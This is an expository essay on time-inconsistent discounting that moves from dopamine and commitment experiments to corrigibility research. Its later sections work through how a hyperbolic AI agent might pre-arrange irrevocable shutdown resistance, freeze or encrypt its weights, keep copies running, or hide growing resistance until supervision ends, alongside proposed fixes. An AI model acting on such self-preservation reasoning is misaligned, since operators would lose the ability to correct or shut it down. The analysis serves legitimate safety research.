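In the study led by Paul Masset, each dopamine neuron discounted exponentially at its own fixed rate, according to *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, an account from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology. Some neurons responded mainly to immediate rewards, while others responded to rewards much further off. In the companion study, Margarida Sousa and colleagues gave mice odors that predicted rewards of different sizes or delays. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025)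 reports that the neurons differed in their sensitivity to reward size and delay, and that their combined activity predicted how the mice behaved while waiting. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found a related pattern in rats, with different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals.

Averaging exponential curves can produce a hyperbola, as in Sozou's theory. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already simulated a learner that worked this way, and Naoshige Uchida, one of Masset's coauthors, thinks the new results seem to support the idea. But whether an animal will change its plans depends on both the neurons' discount rates and how the brain combines their signals over time.

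Suppose half the neurons multiply value by 0.9 for each second of delay and half multiply it by 0.5. A mouse that gave both halves equal weight would choose a reward of 16 now over a reward of 22 one second later, which it would value at 15.4. Five seconds earlier, it would have preferred the 22, valuing it at 6.0 and the 16 at 5.0. If its brain shifted weight towards the neurons that multiply by 0.9 during those five seconds, as Sozou's agent does with its beliefs, the mouse would value the 22 at 19.4 and still choose it.

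Neither account describes an experiment in which mice reversed a choice of this kind. Masset says the next step is to find out how the brain uses these signals in real decisions. The neurons in Sousa's study also became more sensitive to distant rewards when rewards usually came late. If such signals guide choices, an animal's discount curve may partly reflect the delays it is used to. Masset's team suggests a reason unrelated to impatience for the variety in discount rates: artificial agents with several rates learned complex tasks more efficiently than agents with one.

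### Predicting behavior in a new setting

The rats' response to having 3 seconds of waiting rearranged is hard to explain unless they have some preference for early rewards. A hyperbolic preference is also the simplest explanation for reversals in two-way choices. The monkeys' well-timed departures and their response to a visible wait fit better with the view that animals try to maximize their intake but misunderstand some laboratory tasks. Neither account explains the pigeons' reluctance to leave, and no simple rule yet covers all these species. The most reasonable conclusion is that animals prefer earlier rewards, but less strongly than standard two-way tasks suggest.

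A learned or evolved rule can mislead an observer because many different rules produce the same behavior in the environment where the animal acquired them. In the jays' patch, an animal that considered only the next reward would collect as much food as a perfectly patient one, and the difference would appear only when it was offered a two-way choice. In those choices, the animal would take the small reward however long the wait between trials. An observer who had seen only this behavior might wrongly expect the animal to leave every patch early, but it would stay whenever the wait was long enough.

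The same could happen with an artificial agent, though none of these experiments tested one for power seeking. An agent that has learned to compare only the next reward from each option may turn down a larger, later reward in a test and look too impatient for any long scheme. But if it already has a source of money or computing capacity that regularly brings rewards, and giving up that source would mean a long wait for the next reward, the same rule will lead the agent to keep it.

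## Do agents that foresee a change of mind pay to prevent it?

An exponential agent expects its later self to choose as it would choose now, so it never gains by giving up an option unless it wants to influence other agents. A sophisticated inconsistent agent may gain, like the one that would give up as much as 2 on Monday to settle Tuesday's choice, while a naive agent sees no reason to give up anything. Willingness to give up reward for commitment should therefore show that an agent is inconsistent and foresees it, which a single day's choices between dated rewards cannot do.

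### An asset that takes time to sell

Laibson gave this prediction its standard form in 1997. In his model, a consumer can hold two assets with the same return. The consumer can spend one at any time, but must start selling the other, or borrowing against it, one period before the cash arrives.

Suppose an agent has 100 to spend over tomorrow and the day after. It earns no interest, its utility is the logarithm of its spending, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Both days lie in the future, so today it wants to spend 50 on each. If all its money is available tomorrow, it will spend about 67 then and leave 33. If it puts 50 into the slow asset today, it can spend only the other 50 tomorrow. It can order a sale tomorrow, but the cash will arrive a day later, when it originally planned to spend that money.

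The agent would give up 5.7 of its 100 for this protection. An exponential agent would pay nothing, because it would spend 50 a day with either asset. The amount falls quickly as the bias weakens, to 1.6 if β is 0.7 and 0.14 if β is 0.9. A mildly inconsistent agent can therefore have little reason to pay for protection, even if it fully foresees its change of mind.

Laibson assumes that the consumer cannot sign away part of its future wages. He argues that its later selves would renegotiate such a contract, and that American courts do not enforce penalties meant only to compel performance. Because the consumer can lock up only its current wealth, the model predicts that its spending will follow its income.

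At the end of 1994, more than two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets was in pensions, homes, land and other assets that are hard to turn into cash quickly. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because people also hold such assets for their returns, for tax advantages or to live in. A better test would offer people a restriction on their choices that has no other benefit.

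### Pigeons that remove a temptation

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested this on pigeons in 1972. Offered 2 seconds of access to grain immediately or 4 seconds after a 4-second delay, the birds preferred the smaller amount. Rachlin and Green then let the birds decide in advance whether to face this choice or have only the larger, delayed amount available. When they made this decision several seconds ahead, the pigeons gave up the chance to take the smaller amount.

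Hyperbolic discounting predicts that a bird will commit itself to the delayed grain if it can choose early enough. When one grain reward is immediate, a bird with k = 1 per second values it at 2 and the delayed one at 0.8, so it prefers the immediate grain. Eight seconds earlier, it values them at 0.22 and 0.31, so it prefers the delayed grain. The bird should begin to commit itself when the early choice comes more than 3 seconds before the later one.

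Ainslie used a different design in 1974. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a key, or a larger amount later if it held back. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another color that lit up earlier, and pecking it kept the original key from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons pecked the new key consistently. They did not peck it when it had no such effect, so they were not simply pecking anything that lit up.

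Siegel and Rachlin (1995) required pigeons to make a run of pecks, instead of a single peck, for either reward. This made them more likely to choose the larger, later reward. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this effect because both rewards are further away when the run begins.

Pigeons will also choose to face a penalty for taking the smaller reward. In Green and Rachlin's *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons preferred a small, early reward to a large, late one, unless a long blackout followed the small one. They could decide in advance whether to face this choice with or without the blackout. The longer they had to wait before choosing between the rewards, the more they preferred the version with the blackout. Unlike the birds in 1972, they could still take the small reward after committing. They occasionally did and got the blackout too, which was the worst of the three outcomes.

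These experiments are good evidence that the birds' preferences reverse, but weaker evidence that the birds foresee the reversal. By the time Rachlin and Green's pigeons committed themselves, they could have learned from experience that one key led to a small meal and the other to a large one. A bird that compared these remembered outcomes would commit itself without foreseeing that it would change its mind. Even this kind of learning was uncommon in Ainslie's experiment, where seven of the ten birds never consistently used a key that required only a peck.

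### People who restrict themselves

The best-known test in people is *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), run with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 people a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, and 202 people (28%) opened it.

After a year, people who were offered the account had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. This was 81% of their savings before the experiment. The average includes people who declined the account.

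Before the offer, the researchers asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Just over a quarter were more impatient in the first choice. Women in this group were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. The difference for men was 4.6 points and not significant. People who were more impatient in the second choice were no more likely than others to open the account.

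Ashraf and colleagues considered whether women opened accounts to keep money from their husbands rather than from their later selves. Single women were at least as likely as married women to open one, which counts against this explanation, but many single women lived with relatives who might also have asked for money.

Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, gave students tasks with a final deadline and found a robust demand for earlier, self-imposed deadlines.

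Laboratory evidence conflicts on why people restrict their own future choices. In *Restricting Temptations*, men chose between seeing a mildly appealing erotic image at once and a more appealing one after a delay. All trials lasted equally long, so waiting was always better. The men waited more often when they could remove the immediate option in advance, and the most impulsive men benefited most.

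*Conquering the inner couch potato* offered people larger rewards for effort or waiting and found little sign that they committed themselves to prevent failures of willpower. People rarely gave up partway even when they could, and they committed more often when the larger reward was worth more relative to the smaller one. The researchers suggest that removing the alternative makes an activity more attractive because the person no longer gives anything up by doing it. If so, a person might commit without expecting a change of mind.

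### How strong is present bias?

The value of commitment depends on β, and estimates of β vary with what people are choosing. In *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), people were less consistent about work than about money, and those who showed more present bias in scheduling work were more likely to want a binding commitment. Most experiments find some present bias on average, and less of it for money (reviewed in the meta-analyses by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2020, and Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021).

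Experiments may underestimate present bias. Researchers often ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so no single decision is certain to count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and again when the work was imminent. He found far more present bias when the decision was certain to count.

People may also change their plans for reasons unrelated to discounting. Someone who wrongly expects more free time next week will put work off, and will keep doing so unless she corrects the mistake. The economist Matthew Gibson and his coauthors tried to separate this optimism from present bias by testing how people respond to information about their past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of changed plans and were consistent with optimism. An optimist sees no need for commitment,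 which could help explain why many people decline it.

### Why a deadline may be worth less than it costs

Laibson returned to his prediction in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015). By then, researchers had persuaded some people to restrict their own future choices, but usually only a minority, and few would pay much to do so. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, commitment was popular when it was free but not when people had to pay anything for it. Hardly any firms sold commitment products unless behavioral economists or their students were involved.

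His explanation uses a simple model of a one-hour task. The effort costs the agent between $0 and $40, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns each day's cost only that day. Each day of delay adds a further cost. The agent has a β of 0.7, which Laibson considers typical, and no long-run discounting. Before the first day, it can set a binding deadline that forces it to do the task on the first day, whatever the effort costs.

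The table uses his equations to calculate the average total cost, including both effort and delay.

| Cost of each day's delay | $5 | $15 | $25 | $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | $15.97 | $21.31 | $21.88 | $20.00 |
| No deadline, as expected by an agent that thinks its β will be 0.85 | $15.23 | $20.04 | $20.23 | $20.00 |
| Deadline on the first day | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

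If delay costs $5 a day, the agent is better off without a deadline, even though it knows it will procrastinate. It will wait for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. A time-consistent agent would accept any cost up to $20, and its effort and delay would cost $15 in total on average. Present bias adds only about $1 to that total. A deadline would prevent the procrastination, but it would also make the agent work on days when its time was valuable.

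If delay costs $40 a day, the agent acts at once even without a deadline. A deadline helps only when delay costs roughly $11 to $37 a day, and it never saves the agent more than about $2. Laibson roughly estimates that a commitment contract costs $5, including the trouble of arranging it.

Commitment is more valuable when the cost of the effort is less uncertain. If the effort always cost very close to $20 and delay cost $5 a day, a deadline would save the agent about $3.60. Partial naivety makes commitment seem less valuable. With delay at $15 a day, the agent that expects a β of 0.85 thinks a deadline will save it 4 cents, but it would actually save about $1.73. An agent that knows its β would save less, $1.31, because overconfidence about later days also makes the partially naive agent more willing to wait.

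Laibson's argument depends on this kind of task, which the agent can do in a day and a sophisticated agent loses little by delaying. A naive agent can lose all of a longer project's value through endless delay, as with the six-step project, but it doesn't foresee the loss. The agents that would gain most from commitment are therefore often the least willing to pay for it.

### Penalties that are too small

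Laibson's deadline cannot be broken, but many real commitments only penalize giving in. An agent that misjudges itself can incur the penalty without getting the benefit.

Suppose a saver plans to deposit 100 pesos, which will bring her a benefit worth 150 later. If her β is 0.5, the benefit will seem worth only 75 when the deposit is due, so she needs a penalty of more than 25 to make her deposit the money. But if she thinks her β will be 0.6, she expects the benefit to seem worth 90 and a penalty of 11 to be enough. She chooses 11, fails to make the deposit and loses the 11 pesos.

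John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found a similar pattern in another Philippine experiment, with 913 people on low incomes. Half of them could open an account that required regular deposits. Clients set their own penalty for missing deposits, and the money went to charity. About 27% of those offered the account opened one, and 55% of these clients defaulted and paid 150 to 300 pesos, or about a day's wage.

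The account still raised savings. By the date of their savings goal, people offered it had saved 429 pesos more than the control group. An account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested, raised savings by 148 pesos. Averages like these can hide the fact that most of the clients lost money.

Most of the clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed their plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, clients should have stopped at many different points. John also combined measures of inconsistency and perceived temptation to estimate how well people understood their own bias. Among people with equally inconsistent preferences, those who understood their bias better were less likely to open the account, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

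Her comparison with other studies shows that many people who commit themselves don't follow through.

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Followed through, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals before a goal (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year |
| No withdrawals before a goal (John) | 42% | 21% made any deposit after the first |
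| Regular deposits, with a penalty (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Smokers lose their savings if they fail a nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed |
| Gym members lose money if they stay away for 14 days | 12% | 63% never stayed away that long |
| Patients pay in advance for doctor's visits | 14% | 34% went at least once |
| Payments depend on passing an alcohol test | 49% if free, 32% at a cost | 63% passed |

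Offering a commitment can help even when many of the people who accept it miss their target. The offer to smokers raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, although two-thirds of those who accepted it lost their savings. In the alcohol study, which Frank Schilbach ran in India, almost a third of participants chose the restriction even at a cost, an exception to the rule that people won't pay.

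A softer commitment avoids the risk of a large penalty. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) considers one that people already use. An appointment sets a time for an unpleasant task, but the patient can usually cancel if something more important comes up.

### Contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less

People who accept a commitment may not be trying to control themselves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members could choose between receiving $80 unconditionally and receiving it only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A time-consistent member can only lose money by choosing the conditional offer, yet 49% of members chose it. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64% chose it, and when it was 16 visits, 32% did.

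Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Few people can have a self-control problem that calls for both. A better explanation is that people judge such offers imprecisely, so some accept either kind of contract by mistake.

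Whether members accepted a contract also had little to do with how inconsistent they were or thought they were. The researchers measured inconsistency separately, using small payments for each visit. A member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the change the payment will make to her behavior. On average, members valued an extra visit by their later selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. Many people therefore seem willing to pay something to influence their later choices, even though the number of contracts they accept is a poor measure of that willingness.

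The gym members foresaw only about a third of their present bias. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, but members behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84. Some members received information about their past attendance and a warning that people at the gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This lowered their expected β from 0.86 to 0.78 and made them less likely to accept contracts to exercise more.

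The contract for 12 visits added about 3.5 visits among members who received it at random. But people who chose the contracts lost an estimated $8 to $19 on average, depending on the threshold. Many missed the target and lost the $80, while others put off their visits, then crowded too many into the last days. A subsidy for each visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

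In Laibson's model, more self-knowledge makes commitment more attractive, but in both field experiments people with more insight were less likely to accept it. This is probably because John's savers and the gym members could break their commitments, so those who better foresaw their lapses also expected to lose the money. Nobody can break the deadline in Laibson's model, so a better forecast of procrastination only makes the deadline look more useful.

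### Agents with other costs

Awareness of inconsistency alone therefore predicts commitment poorly. Whether an agent commits also depends on how much the commitment costs, how uncertain the agent's circumstances are and whether it can still give in. An artificial agent could differ from people in each of these respects, but none of these experiments tested one.

The price of a contract may matter less to an agent that repeats the same kind of task. If delay costs $15 a day, Laibson's deadline saves a sophisticated agent $1.31 on one task, which does not justify a $5 contract. An agent that could pay the $5 once and apply the same restriction to every later task would recover the cost after four tasks. It would also find it easier to control itself with a personal rule, and so might not need the contract.

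An agent that can write its own code might also keep most of the flexibility that a deadline takes away. People have to use crude deadlines partly because nobody else can verify how costly an hour of effort is to them on a given day. A program that could measure this cost might adopt a rule to act once the cost falls below $20. With delay at $5 a day, this rule would save it about $1, whereas a deadline would cost it an extra $4. An agent that could freeze its discount weights would get the same result without a separate rule for each task.

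An artificial agent would still need to know its own bias, and people predict theirs badly even after a lifetime of broken plans. The contrast between Laibson's deadline and the field experiments suggests a way to test such an agent. Researchers could show it an accurate record of the plans it had dropped. It should then become more willing to pay for restrictions it cannot break and less willing to accept small penalties it would probably incur.

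## Does self-binding make an agent harder to correct?

An agent binds itself to stop its later self from acting on different preferences. But operators who correct an agent want to change the preferences it acts on. If the agent puts its code, money or plans where its later self can't reach them, its operators may not be able to reach them either.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies Omohundro's point about goal protection to correction. An agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different utility function will still judge a change to that function by its current one, so it has a reason to prevent the change and perhaps to deceive its programmers.

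According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent accepts correction without deceiving its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new agents. Self-binding mainly threatens the last requirement. An agent that freezes its discount weights changes only how it trades off outcomes at different dates, but if it also encrypts the code that contains those weights, neither its programmers nor its later selves can change that code.

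Freezing its discount weights can make an agent less open to correction, even without encryption. On Monday, an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t) wants its Tuesday self to wait for 30 on Wednesday instead of taking 16 on Tuesday. Its programmers could make the Tuesday self wait by replacing its discounting with an exponential factor of 0.6 per day, so for this choice the agent should welcome the change on Monday. Once it has frozen its own weights, it will wait anyway, and the programmers' change could only make it worse off by its own standards. This is an inference, and it applies only to corrections of the agent's time preference.

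### A shutdown on day 9

Suppose the same agent expects its operators to shut it down on day 9. It can prevent this by giving up 4 that day, and it would then earn 3 on each of days 10 and 11, after which its work ends anyway. On day 0 it values the earnings at 3/11 + 3/12, or 0.52, and the loss at 4/10, or 0.40, so it wants its later self to prevent the shutdown. On day 9 it values the earnings at 3/2 + 3/3, or 2.50, and the loss at 4, so it lets the shutdown happen.

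| Day | Value of the later earnings | Cost of preventing shutdown | Does the agent want to pay on day 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.75 | 2.00 | No |
| 9 | 2.50 | 4.00 | No |

A naive agent plans to resist shutdown but then lets it happen. Operators who read its plans on day 4 would find an intention to resist that it will never carry out. A sophisticated agent knows that it will give in, so until day 7 it has a reason to arrange resistance that it can't cancel, such as a program that makes the payment automatically. On day 0 it would give up as much as 0.12 for this arrangement. Without a way to bind itself, it also lets the shutdown happen.

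An exponential agent judges the payment the same way every day. It wants to pay only if δ is above about 0.76. It gains nothing by arranging its resistance early, unless early resistance is easier or more likely to work.

The example suggests that operators could learn little from asking a hyperbolic agent about an imminent shutdown. On day 9 the agent would honestly say that resisting isn't worth the cost, even if it had set up the automatic payment a week earlier. Short notice would help, because an agent that first hears of the shutdown on day 8 never wants to resist it. But a sophisticated agent that expects a shutdown on some unknown date could still prepare for it.

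### Compensation for shutting down

Soares and colleagues consider whether designers could remove an agent's motive to resist shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. The agent gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely. If the reward is too high, the agent will give up some utility to make a press more likely, and might behave harmfully to provoke one. In their simplest model, setting the reward equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button removes both motives.

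That model has only one decision before the button, so the reward has to match the lost earnings only once. For an agent with sliding weights, the two have to match every day, and no single payment on day 9 can achieve this. A reward of 2.50 would match the lost earnings on day 9, but on day 0 the agent would value the reward at 0.25 and the earnings at 0.52, so it would prefer to keep running. A reward of 5.23 would match on day 0, but by day 9 it would be worth more than twice the lost earnings, giving the agent a reason to seek shutdown. For an exponential agent with δ = 0.9, a reward of 5.13 matches the lost earnings every day.

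Designers could solve this problem by crediting the agent with 3 on day 10 and 3 on day 11 after a shutdown. Both futures would then bring the same rewards on the same dates, so the agent would value them equally under any discount function. But agents indifferent to the button can still fail in other ways, and Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for altering any goal so that an agent with the altered goal accepts updates. The method meets four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. An extension addresses the remaining condition, which requires any new agents the agent builds to be corrigible too. A self-binding agent would probably need the extension, since a rewritten version of itself is much like a new agent.

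### Why resistance may grow after the repair

If the agent freezes its weights on day 0, it will still want to pay on day 9, because it will then value the later earnings at 5.23, more than the cost of 4.

Two earlier results suggest that a frozen hyperbolic agent will give up more to avoid shutdown the longer it has been running since the repair. Such an agent becomes more patient as time passes, and Thornley's Third Theorem implies that more patient agents will give up more to influence their shutdown. Neither Thornley nor Miller and Yampolskiy draw this conclusion, so it is an inference from their results. The table shows the most that an agent earning 3 a day would give up to keep running.

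| Days since the repair | Highest price for 2 more days | Highest price for 100 more days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 22.2 |
| 9 | 5.23 | 70.6 |
| 99 | 5.91 | 207.2 |

An agent that never repaired itself would stay in the top row. An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 would sacrifice up to 5.13 for two more days and 27.0 for 100 more, at any age. A test of the frozen agent soon after the repair would therefore badly underestimate its later resistance, while the same test would remain accurate for the exponential agent.

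The increase is large only if the agent has a long future to protect. With two days left, it will never give up more than the 6 it could earn. The agent must also lack other reasons to accept shutdown, such as respect for human requests, which Thorstad thinks many agents may have.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might postpone its repair until it was free of human control. If it did, its willingness to pay would stay in the top row while people supervised it and rise only after they lost control. Tests during supervision would not detect the increase.

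### When an agent wants outside enforcement

An agent's distrust of its later selves can also make it easier to correct. People often ask others to hold them to a plan, as students do when they choose early deadlines. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a person who expects to put off cleaning his room promises his roommate $1,000 if he doesn't clean it tomorrow. An artificial agent might give its operators similar power over its later self.

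Suppose the operators want to take the agent offline for repairs on day 9. If it refuses, it earns an extra 4 that day but loses 3 on each of days 10 and 11 because of the unrepaired fault. This swaps the gains and losses in the shutdown example. On day 0 the agent wants its later self to accept the repairs, because it values the losses at 0.52 and the extra earnings at 0.40. On day 9 it values them at 2.50 and 4, so it wants to refuse. A sophisticated agent therefore has a reason on day 0 to give its operators a switch that it can't override.

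The difference comes from the order of the drawbacks and benefits. The agent had a reason to bind itself to resist the shutdown because preventing it had immediate drawbacks and later benefits. Refusing the repairs benefits the agent immediately and does damage later, which gives it a reason to bind itself to cooperate.

This cooperation has limits. The agent wants the repairs only to serve its own aims, so it would not want the operators to use the switch to give it different goals. It would prefer an enforcer with narrow powers, like the roommate in the example, who can collect $1,000 if the room is dirty but has no say in how its owner uses it. If only a general switch were available, the agent might accept it in order to control its later self, and its operators could then use the switch for other corrections. They could not count on this for long, since an agent that later learned to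 freeze its weights would no longer need the switch.

The enforcer could also be someone other than the operators. On day 0 of the shutdown example, the agent could hire a company to keep a copy of it running whatever its later self said. That contract would bind the agent in much the same way as the promise to the roommate, but it would also make the agent harder to correct.

Miller and Yampolskiy also describe the option of giving the later self less information. Knowing that its past self was better informed, the later self might follow its inherited instructions because departing from them could be a worse mistake. Operators could find it hard to persuade such an agent to accept a change, even if they had good reasons for it.

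An agent that is unsure of its goals has a better reason to accept correction than one that only distrusts its later selves. *Corrigibility Transformation* discusses the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. The agent accepts shutdown because it learns something about its goal from the person's decision. An agent that only distrusts its later selves is confident about its goal, so it learns nothing from being told to change it. However, the off-switch result applies only if designers have already built an agent that tries to serve a person's interests, which is an unsolved problem.

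### Agents that care little about the future

Designers could try to limit resistance by making agents impatient. Thornley suggests training them with smaller rewards for later successes, so they would have less reason to care whether they keep running. He considers this promising, even though it would make the agents less useful.

The table shows the tradeoff for an exponential agent that earns 3 at every future step unless its operators shut it down.

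| Discount factor δ | Most it would pay now to avoid permanent shutdown | Longest it would wait for a reward twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 27 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 297 | 68 steps |

If interfering with the shutdown button always required the agent to give up at least 30, designers could safely use a discount factor of 0.9 but not 0.99. Thornley thinks the key question for the approach is whether people can ensure that interfering always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. This could become harder as agents become more capable and find ways to interfere that require smaller sacrifices.

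The shape of the discount function also matters for this design. An exponential agent with δ = 0.54 values the earnings in the day-9 example at about 2.50 on day 9, just as the hyperbolic agent does. But the exponential agent never wants to pay 4 to prevent the shutdown, while the hyperbolic agent wants to pay until day 7. A hyperbolic agent that could freeze its weights would also become more patient over time. An exponential agent has no such reason to rewrite its discounting, so its impatience is more likely to last. Miller and Yampolskiy likewise urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can, because an agent that isn't aligned with its own future self is harder to align with people.

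An impatient agent may still rewrite other parts of itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study this using Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification. They calculate how much value, measured with the correct discount factor, an agent could lose if its own discount factor is too low. The worst possible loss does not grow with time, and the ability to self-modify does not increase it. The agent still makes the best choices by its own discount factor, so it never turns itself into something it considers worse.

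An agent that makes small mistakes has no such protection. Suppose its choices can fall short of the best available by at most ε, measured in discounted value at the start. A loss of L at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × L at the start, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent may therefore accept a modification that leads to a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. If rewards never exceed 1 per step, the most it can lose at any time is 1/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01, the agent could lose everything by step 67 if γ = 0.9, or by step 918 if γ = 0.99.

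These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that typical agents will do so badly. But the calculation shows another drawback of impatience. An agent that cares little about the distant future also cares little about what its distant successors will be like, including whether people can correct them. Tětek and colleagues leave human correction out of their model and present their results as a reason to do more research on corrigibility. They also assume exponential discounting. With sliding weights, an agent's present and later selves can disagree about whether a modification is an improvement, so the guarantee for impatient agents may not hold.

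### Comparing only futures of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to make agents accept shutdown without making them impatient. He proposes training an agent to have preferences between futures that last equally long, but none between futures of different lengths. He also expects that competent agents won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely when they have no preference among the outcomes. For example, a customer with no favorite flavor on an ice cream prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Thornley proves from these conditions that the agent will never give anything up to shift probability between shorter and longer futures, a property he calls Neutrality.

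In his example, an agent that wants to make paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none at first but has a 90% chance of surviving to make 2. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown. But the agent allows shutdown, because doing so yields more paperclips whether its life is short or long. It makes 1 instead of none if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if its life is long.

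Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you didn't pay, but it ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone offers to protect your parked car for $10. He says refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windshield than save $10 and lose it. His agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but not Thorstad's complaint that such agents give up useful work.

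Early tests suggest that the training partly works. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on choices between fixed futures. They then gave the models a new kind of problem, where they could accept a lower score at every run length in return for a better chance of a longer run. The average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. A neutral model would have a probability of zero. One of the models also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every run length.

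In principle, a changing discount function should not by itself make such an agent resist shutdown. In the day-9 example, an agent that gives up 4 and is shut down anyway gets nothing in return. If it survives, it earns the same 3 on each of the next two days whether or not it gave up the 4. Giving up the 4 is worse at both lengths for any positive discount weights, on day 0 as well as on day 9, so the earlier self has no reason to arrange resistance. This extension of Thornley's argument is an inference.

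The agent could still be inconsistent about other things. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user now or invest to earn $3 at the next step, if it is still running then. His full rule adds up the agent's utility at each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Before any discounting, taking the $1 counts as 1 at both lengths, for a total of 2, while investing counts as 3 at the longer length only. If the agent discounts rewards within each length, it invests when the step after the choice has more than two-thirds the weight of the step of the choice itself. If a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t), the agent plans to invest when the choice is two or more steps away but takes the $1 when the time comes, so it has a reason to bind itself.

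That binding could block shutdown by accident. Thornley considers an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button only because the site is convenient. He suggests giving operators several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This precaution might work less well against a lock meant to stop anyone from interfering with the agent's plans, because it could block several shutdown methods at once.

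Copies raise a similar problem. Thornley is not very worried that his agents will build others that resist shutdown, because an agent can easily copy itself exactly, and an exact copy would also accept shutdown. But an agent with sliding weights has a reason to want a copy with frozen weights instead, because that copy will carry out the agent's present plans. Making it might require further training, which could damage the copy's neutrality about how long it runs. Designers who use his proposal therefore have good reason to combine it with exponential discounting.

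Even then, the proposal covers shutdown but not other forms of correction. If operators rewrite an agent's goals, it may run for just as long as it would have otherwise. Because the two futures are equally long, the agent can prefer one to the other, so it may still give something up to keep its current goals.

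## What time preferences do artificial agents have?

Designers can train an agent with an exponential discount factor, but the trained agent may not weigh the future that way. The factor is a setting in the learning algorithm that discounts rewards by the step, such as a move in a game, and engineers often choose its value to keep learning stable. An agent's time preference is the pattern in its choices between earlier and later outcomes, whatever the training setting was. How long a task the agent can carry out is a matter of competence, which is separate from time preference.

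A chess program trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per move has learned nothing about whether 100 dollars today is better than 200 dollars next year. A coding agent may finish a day-long project without having any preference about what happens after it submits the code. A chatbot may choose on a questionnaire to wait ten years for a larger payment, yet lose track of a ten-minute task.

### Training agents with hyperbolic weights

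Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Most methods estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows, where γ is the training discount factor. This formula works only for exponential discounting, which applies the same factor at every step.

William Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got around this by treating the hyperbola as a weighted average of exponential curves, as Sozou's theory does and dopamine neurons may do. Their program learned a separate set of values for each of several exponential discount factors and took the action with the highest weighted average. It used the same weights at every step, so it always measured delays from the present. Moghimi and colleagues point out that such a program may not choose the best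 actions for any single goal fixed at the start.

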